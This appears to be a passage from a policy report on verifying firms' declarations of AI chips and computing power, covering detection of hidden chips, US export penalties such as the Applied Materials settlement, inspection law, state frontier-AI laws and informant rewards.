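The paper also separates two tasks that tend to get mixed up in compute declarations. The first is checking that a firm's declared uses of chips are accurate. The second is ruling out undeclared uses, which means accounting for all the activity in known data centres and making sure that nobody has a hidden one or a large, scattered collection of chips. Taps and meters are mainly useful for known data centres, because somebody has to install them. Finding hidden chips depends more on people, supply records and outside searches,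 so fewer of the layers help with the second, harder task.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes starting with the chips and their supply chain "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". Its reasons are that covert data centres may be hard to detect, few companies make the chips, and new training methods let many separate sites work together. The reconciliation above also supports starting with chips, since serial numbers can resolve a discrepancy that megawatt figures cannot. But a supply-chain count can miss chips that were already in use when it began, so the paper also recommends monitoring data centres.

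Much of the technology that the two papers discuss does not exist yet or needs years of work. A domestic regulator could build simpler layers of verification now from suppliers' delivery records, electricity meters, audited accounts and random inspections. These would be easier to evade than the most ambitious designs, but an American firm would find it harder than a government to falsify electricity records because it has much less control over its electricity company.

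### Small sites, shared buildings and chips in storage

A firm could try to avoid detection by spreading its chips across several buildings. A single building holding the missing 12,000 H100s would need about 21 MW, which would put it on the electricity companies' list of customers above 10 MW. If the firm divided the chips evenly among twelve buildings, each would need only 1.75 MW and none would be on the list. Satellite analysts would be unlikely to notice them either. Epoch AI acknowledges that sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power.

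Lowering the cut-off to 1 MW would catch all twelve, but the regulator would have to sort through many more factories, offices and ordinary data centres. A register like the EU's, whose threshold is low enough to cover each building, would help if operators complied. A firm that scatters its chips also needs more leases, more staff and, if it wants to train one large model, fast links between the sites. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* warns that groups of around 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together, and says it may be necessary to monitor even fairly small sites.

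In a shared building, the meter on the grid connection shows only the total for all the tenants. Suppose a firm secretly rents 20 MW, enough for about 11,400 H100s, in a 100 MW data centre. The building is easy to find and may well be in Epoch AI's database, and its landlord may have filed an accurate report under the EU scheme, but none of this reveals the firm's share. The landlord knows the share, because landlords usually charge large tenants for the power they reserve or use. The regulator would therefore need a list of the tenants and their megawatts.

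Cloud companies are even harder to check, because they can move a customer's work between machines while the building's total power use hardly changes. The regulator would have to rely on the provider's logs of chip-hours.

Chips in storage use no electricity and need no cooling, so none of these methods can detect them. If the firm's 12,000 undeclared chips are in crates, the electricity estimate will be correct for the chips in use but will miss the stored ones. Only supplier records, warehouse contracts, insurance policies and inspections can help find them. Stored chips perform no calculations, so they are less urgent for a regulator mainly concerned with what a firm can train this month.

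Undeclared chips can quickly become an urgent problem if the firm has somewhere to install them. The regulator can monitor how much room the firm has by comparing the capacity of each grid connection with its current peak demand. If the firm has 230 MW of connections for its data centres and its peak demand is 190 MW, it has room for about 23,000 more H100s, almost twice as many as are missing from its declaration.

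## Legal powers, penalties and informants

A regulator that suspects a firm of leaving chips out of its declaration needs the power to demand the firm's records and a penalty large enough to deter lying. American export law provides much of this for goods that cross a border. Congress would have to create most of these powers for chips that stay in the United States, although lying to a federal agency is already a crime.

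### What a false declaration could cost

Under section 1001 of the federal criminal code, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years, even if the statement was not under oath. The section would apply to compute declarations as soon as a federal regulator began collecting them. It already applies to the reports (monthly, according to Stan) that the November 2026 rule requires on chips for American companies in five countries.

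It is easier to prosecute a firm for declaring chips it doesn't have than for omitting chips it does have. A firm that lists 600 chips it sold last year has plainly made a false statement. If it leaves out chips, prosecutors have to prove that it knew about them and understood that the form asked for them. If the form only asks what the firm "has", the firm could argue that this didn't cover rented chips or those held by subsidiaries. The regulator should therefore make a named executive certify, after a reasonable search, that the list is complete and includes both. Executives of listed companies can already get up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying false accounts.

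The penalties for export violations are heavier. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Penalties* lists a criminal maximum of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation. The civil maximum is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which bars the company from any transaction under the export rules and makes it illegal for others to take part in one with it. It can impose a temporary denial for up to 180 days without hearing the company first. A conviction for false statements can lead to a denial of up to ten years.

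To put a foreign company on the Entity List, the government needs only specific facts that give it "reasonable cause to believe" the company threatens US interests. It can therefore cut off a foreign cloud company, as it did Megaspeed, long before it could convict anyone. The rule extending these restrictions to subsidiaries is suspended until 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

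The Entity List and denial orders would have little effect on an American developer that keeps all its chips at home, because the list is for foreign parties and the orders restrict exports. Congress could instead forbid suppliers to sell or rent chips to a firm that refuses to explain a large discrepancy. The penalty would be severe, because a developer without new chips could fall behind its rivals within months. The firm would need a quick way to appeal, since a mistaken order could do lasting damage before a court reversed it.

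### The deterrence condition in a real settlement

A penalty deters a firm that weighs the odds only if:

p × F > G

Here p is the chance that the government detects and punishes the violation, F is the penalty, and G is what the firm gains by breaking the rule. All three are usually hard to estimate, but one recent settlement provides figures for the penalty and the gain.

Applied Materials, a Californian maker of chipmaking tools, sold ion implanters, which embed charged atoms in silicon, to the Chinese chip foundry SMIC. In September 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told the company that it needed a licence for these sales. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, the company then partly built the equipment in Massachusetts, finished it in South Korea and shipped it to SMIC without a licence. BIS charged the company with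 56 violations involving equipment worth $126.25 million. The company paid $252.5 million, twice the equipment's value and the legal maximum, according to BIS's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS for Illegally Exporting* (2026).

Whether such a penalty would have deterred the company depends on how one measures the gain:

| Measure of the gain | Amount | Break-even chance of punishment |
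|---|---|---|
| Profit on the equipment, assuming a 50% margin | $63 million | 25% |
| Full price of the equipment | $126 million | 50% |
| One year's implanter revenue from SMIC | $112–150 million | 44–59% |
| One year's loss if SMIC took all its business elsewhere | Over $1 billion | Impossible: over 100% |

For a single illegal sale, profit is the best measure of what the seller gains. The law caps the fine at twice the sale price, so even the maximum fine outweighs the profit only if the chance of being fined is more than half the profit margin. But Applied Materials was worried about permanently losing SMIC's business to foreign competitors, and no fine within the legal limit could outweigh that loss.

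Delay weakens the deterrent further, and nearly five years passed between the first shipment and the settlement. A firm that expects to earn 10 per cent a year on its money would value a $252.5 million fine due in five years at about $157 million today. This raises the 25 per cent in the first row to 40 per cent.

Applied Materials may never have done this calculation. According to the order, the company made the shipments because its trade staff mistakenly thought that enough work in South Korea would make the equipment foreign. That test comes from customs law and is not in the export rules. Clear rules do more to prevent honest mistakes than larger fines do, though larger fines give a company more reason to ask BIS before it ships.

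The settlement also includes a three-year denial of export privileges, which BIS suspended on condition that the company pays on time and completes two audits of its equipment sales to China. The suspended denial is probably a stronger threat than the fine. Applied Materials earned about 90 per cent of its $25.8 billion revenue overseas in fiscal 2022, so losing a tenth of its foreign sales would cost it about $2.3 billion a year.

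A firm that leaves chips off a form makes no illegal sale, so a compute law would need another basis for setting the fine. Suppose that hiding 12,000 chips saves a firm $20 million in compliance costs. A fixed fine of $1 million would not deter it even if detection were certain. If the maximum fine were twice the value of the hidden hardware, it could reach $960 million at $40,000 a chip. A 2.1 per cent chance of paying that maximum would be enough to deter the firm.

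But a court might find such a fine excessive. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not keep all of the $357,144 that a traveller had failed to declare when leaving the country. The money was lawful and his only crime was not reporting it, so the Court found that forfeiting all of it would be grossly disproportionate. A firm with legally bought chips would make the same argument. The regulator could answer it more easily if the fine also depended on how long the firm had lied and what duties it had avoided.

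### The enforcement record

In a joint statement of 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that seventeen defendants had been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office. Most of the accusations remain unproven. The departments also claimed an eighteen-fold rise in monetary penalties for export violations. This seems to refer to the increase from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025 that Kessler reported to Congress.

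That increase is weak evidence that BIS is catching more violators, because a few large cases determine each year's total. The *Issue Brief* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) gives a median annual total of $29 million in civil and criminal penalties since fiscal 2011, with a range from $2.4 million to over $1 billion. The Applied Materials fine was nearly 16 times the total BIS imposed in 2024. Other recent penalties include $95 million for Cadence, which sells chip-design software, and $36 million for the German company Bosch. None of these three cases concerned accelerators.

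Peters, who runs BIS's enforcement unit, told Congress that the financial penalties are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors". He compared the cap of roughly $374,000 per violation, which rises to twice the value of the sale if that is greater, with about $1.2 million per violation under the rules for arms exports. The difference matters mainly for small sales. The equipment in the Applied Materials case was worth about $2.25 million per violation, so twice its value far exceeded both figures.

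Prosecutors have also begun to reward companies that cooperate. Bosch became the first to avoid criminal charges under a new Justice Department policy, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*. MLex's *Extreme Networks gets first US 'near-miss' deal in illicit Russia exports case* describes the first settlement under the policy with a company that fell just short of its conditions. A compute regulator could similarly reduce or waive the fine for a firm that corrects its declaration before anyone challenges it. Most errors will be innocent, and a firm that expects the full penalty for an old mistake has a reason to keep hiding it.

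#### Civil and criminal inquiries at once

Before Commerce paused its Megaspeed inquiry, BIS agents inspected the company in June 2025 with Singaporean law enforcement and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.

Such pauses are common because civil and criminal inquiries interfere with each other. A witness who fears prosecution can refuse to answer a civil investigator's questions. Secrecy rules usually prevent prosecutors from giving a civil agency the evidence they have put before a grand jury, the panel that decides on charges. If the agency continues its inquiry, its requests for documents may reveal to suspects what prosecutors are looking for.

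Waiting for prosecutors also risks missing the deadline for a civil export case, which is normally five years. Mondaq reports that Peters has asked Congress for more time. The earliest charge against Applied Materials concerned November 2020, more than five years before the settlement, so the company had probably agreed to extend the deadline. A compute regulator that waited would lack a reliable count in the meantime. Congress could reduce this problem by letting inspectors keep counting chips during a criminal case while prosecutors investigate who lied.

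### Powers abroad and at home

Even a government that agrees to a BIS visit may not help enforce American rules afterwards. Singapore's police joined the Megaspeed visit, but the country acts only on breaches of its own law and does not enforce other states' unilateral export restrictions, according to EconoTimes. Fines are also hard to collect because, as IAPS points out, small resellers in Singapore or Malaysia may have no presence in the US and too little money to pay.

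| | Abroad | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a site | Consent of the company, often also of the state | Consent or a warrant, with few exceptions |
| Obtaining records | Request to the company or its government | Subpoena, which a court can enforce |
| Response to a refusal | Unverified List, then Entity List | Court order, then penalties for contempt |

A domestic regulator would rely most on administrative subpoenas, which are demands for records that an agency issues without a judge. Courts generally enforce them if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the records are relevant and the demand is not too vague. The agency does not first have to show that anyone broke the law, so it could ask every large electricity company for a list of its data-centre customers. A company cannot withhold records on the ground that they would incriminate it, because the constitutional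 privilege against self-incrimination protects only individuals.

Subpoenas are of little use if the records no longer exist. Export rules require companies to keep records for five years, and a compute law could require the same for invoices, serial numbers, leases and disposal receipts.

Entering a building is harder because the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, also protects businesses. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant if the owner objected. A judge could issue one without evidence of a violation if a neutral plan had selected the site, and inspectors could obtain it without warning the owner. Random sampling, which makes inspections statistically sound, would therefore also help to make them lawful. If the plan covered every data centre above a certain size, inspectors could seek warrants for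 sites that no firm had declared.

Some industries are so closely regulated that inspectors need no warrant. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed warrantless inspections of vehicle dismantlers, provided that the inspections serve a substantial government interest, that they would not work if officials needed a warrant, and that the law limits when and what officials may search. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court refused to add hotels to these industries and said it had recognised only four, which were alcohol, firearms, mining and vehicle scrapyards. Data centres have no comparable history of regulation, so a chip regulator should plan to obtain warrants.

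### The three state AI laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects employees who report a serious danger if their job is to assess or manage such risks, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

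New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires safety frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in revenue, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The Act appears to add no whistleblower protection, though New York's general labour law already forbids retaliation against employees who report illegal conduct.

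Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois also has a general whistleblower law that covers employees of AI firms.

None of the three laws requires a count of chips. Training compute helps determine which developers the laws cover, so a state investigating whether a developer had crossed the threshold could ask for its training records. An auditor checking a safety framework has no particular reason to count chips. A technician who knew about an undeclared data hall would probably fall outside California's whistleblower protection, which covers staff who work on safety risks.

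### Informants

A large hidden site needs many people to install the servers, replace broken parts and pay the electricity bill, and any of them could expose a building that appears in none of the regulator's records. Informants are therefore one of the few sources that work as well for undeclared chips as for missing ones.

Nobody seems to have published how often tips start export cases. In a 2024 worldwide survey of workplace fraud, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that tips exposed 43 per cent of the cases, far more than any other method. Export cases may differ, but IAPS reports that, after an anonymous tip, Singapore arrested three people in March 2025 over $390 million of AI servers.

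Outsiders can also find violations without inside knowledge. Front companies obtained more than 2.9 million AI chip dies from TSMC for the Chinese company Huawei. This came to light after the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei product. TechInsights notified TSMC, which then reported the violation, but millions of chips had already gone to China, according to Lawfare.

#### Existing rewards and the Senate bill

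The US government already pays informants in other fields. The SEC, the securities regulator, gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects in large cases, and IAPS credits the programme with helping to generate over $6 billion in penalties in a decade. A Treasury programme covers money laundering and sanctions violations. It can also reward some tips about illegal exports, but only if the Treasury or the Justice Department takes action, so an informant receives nothing when BIS alone imposes a fine, as it did on Applied Materials.

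The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would fill this gap. It would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected, keep their identities confidential, protect them from retaliation and require a formal investigation of credible reports within 60 days (Office of Senator Mike Rounds, *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China Unanimously Passes*). Under those terms, a tip that led to the Applied Materials fine could have earned between $25 million and $76 million. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026. The House version cleared committee on 22 April, and CongressDocket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists no later action on it.

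Critics of earlier reward schemes worried that employees would exaggerate, or go to the government before telling their employer. The SEC makes informants swear that their information is true and bans people who file frivolous reports. IAPS adds that three-quarters of SEC whistleblowers in fiscal 2021 had first tried to report internally. A harder objection to answer is that BIS already has more leads than it can investigate. IAPS replies that insiders would bring better evidence, which is plausible, and that the fines could pay for more investigators. But it warns that BIS would have a reason to pursue unjust penalties if it could spend the fines on enforcement generally, so it recommends limiting the fund to rewards and the programme's core costs.

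The bill concerns export violations, so an employee who reported undeclared chips in Texas would get no reward. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, proposed a confidential channel for workers at AI companies to tell BIS about national security risks, but no payment, in its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024). A compute regulator could combine that channel with rewards and extend both to the contractors, landlords and electricians who build and run the sites.

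### Secrecy, leaks and the burden of reporting

Federal law partly protects the plans, prices and site addresses that AI firms want to keep secret. Officials who leak trade secrets can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year. An agency can usually refuse public requests for commercial information that a company keeps private. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it publishes trade secrets after promising by law to keep them confidential.

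These safeguards do not bind everyone equally. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licence applications from Nvidia and AMD under the Export Control Reform Act. The companies had applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) called the release the most detailed in the act's history. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren had invoked a statutory power to demand information on chip export enforcement (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute to Require the Trump Administration*, 2026).

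Congress has good reasons to examine how an agency uses its powers, and the licence figures were of public interest. But firms have a recent example of confidential filings becoming public. A compute law could give congressional committees access to the totals while requiring a vote and notice to the firm before anyone published site addresses or prices.

The regulator could also keep the most sensitive records out of government files by having accredited auditors inspect serial numbers, contracts and floor plans at the firm's offices. The auditors would then send the regulator only the totals and any discrepancies. To keep the auditors independent, the regulator would have to choose them, or at least rotate them, and it would need the right to repeat some audits itself. The Applied Materials settlement provides less independence because it requires internal audits.

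High thresholds are the simplest way to limit the burden. The Future of Life Institute recommended a registry of individual chips in clusters above 10^20 operations per second, but noted that 10^19 might be more appropriate. At its theoretical peak, a cluster at the higher threshold could complete a 10^26-operation training run in under 12 days, while one at the lower threshold would need about 116. The lower threshold equals about 5,050 H100s at their 8-bit speed. A firm with that much hardware already tracks it for insurance and repairs, so most of the extra work would be reporting it consistently.

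Firms also need somebody to answer their questions. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* notes that government training and outreach have slowed while export penalties have risen. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, proposes steps to keep the resulting burden manageable. A new declaration would raise many questions about leases and subsidiaries in its first year. If the regulator published its answers, honest firms would make fewer mistakes, and it would be harder for dishonest firms to claim they misunderstood the rules.

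### When the seller polices its customers

A chip seller knows its customers better than any regulator, but loses money whenever it turns one away. Applied Materials had software that automatically blocked shipments to SMIC. Its staff manually overrode the block if a shipment passed the company's own checklist, which was based on the wrong legal test. At the time, one manager was warning that competitors were "knocking on [SMIC's] door". The staff may have believed the checklist was correct, but nobody without a stake in the sales had to approve it.

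The House Foreign Affairs Committee made a more serious accusation against Nvidia, saying that some of its licence requests relied on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to help sell advanced chips to Chinese companies. Conflicts can also be personal. A relationship between a supplier's chief executive and a customer's executive is a problem even if it never affects a sale, because compliance staff who want to refuse the customer should not have to wonder whether the chief executive will object.

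Some politicians want to make sellers check their customers more thoroughly. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a House member wants the government to enforce a Biden-era rule on chipmakers' customer checks. A regulator could also make sellers report every compliance block they override, with the reason and the name of the person who approved it. It could then investigate a sample of the overrides, starting with the largest customers.
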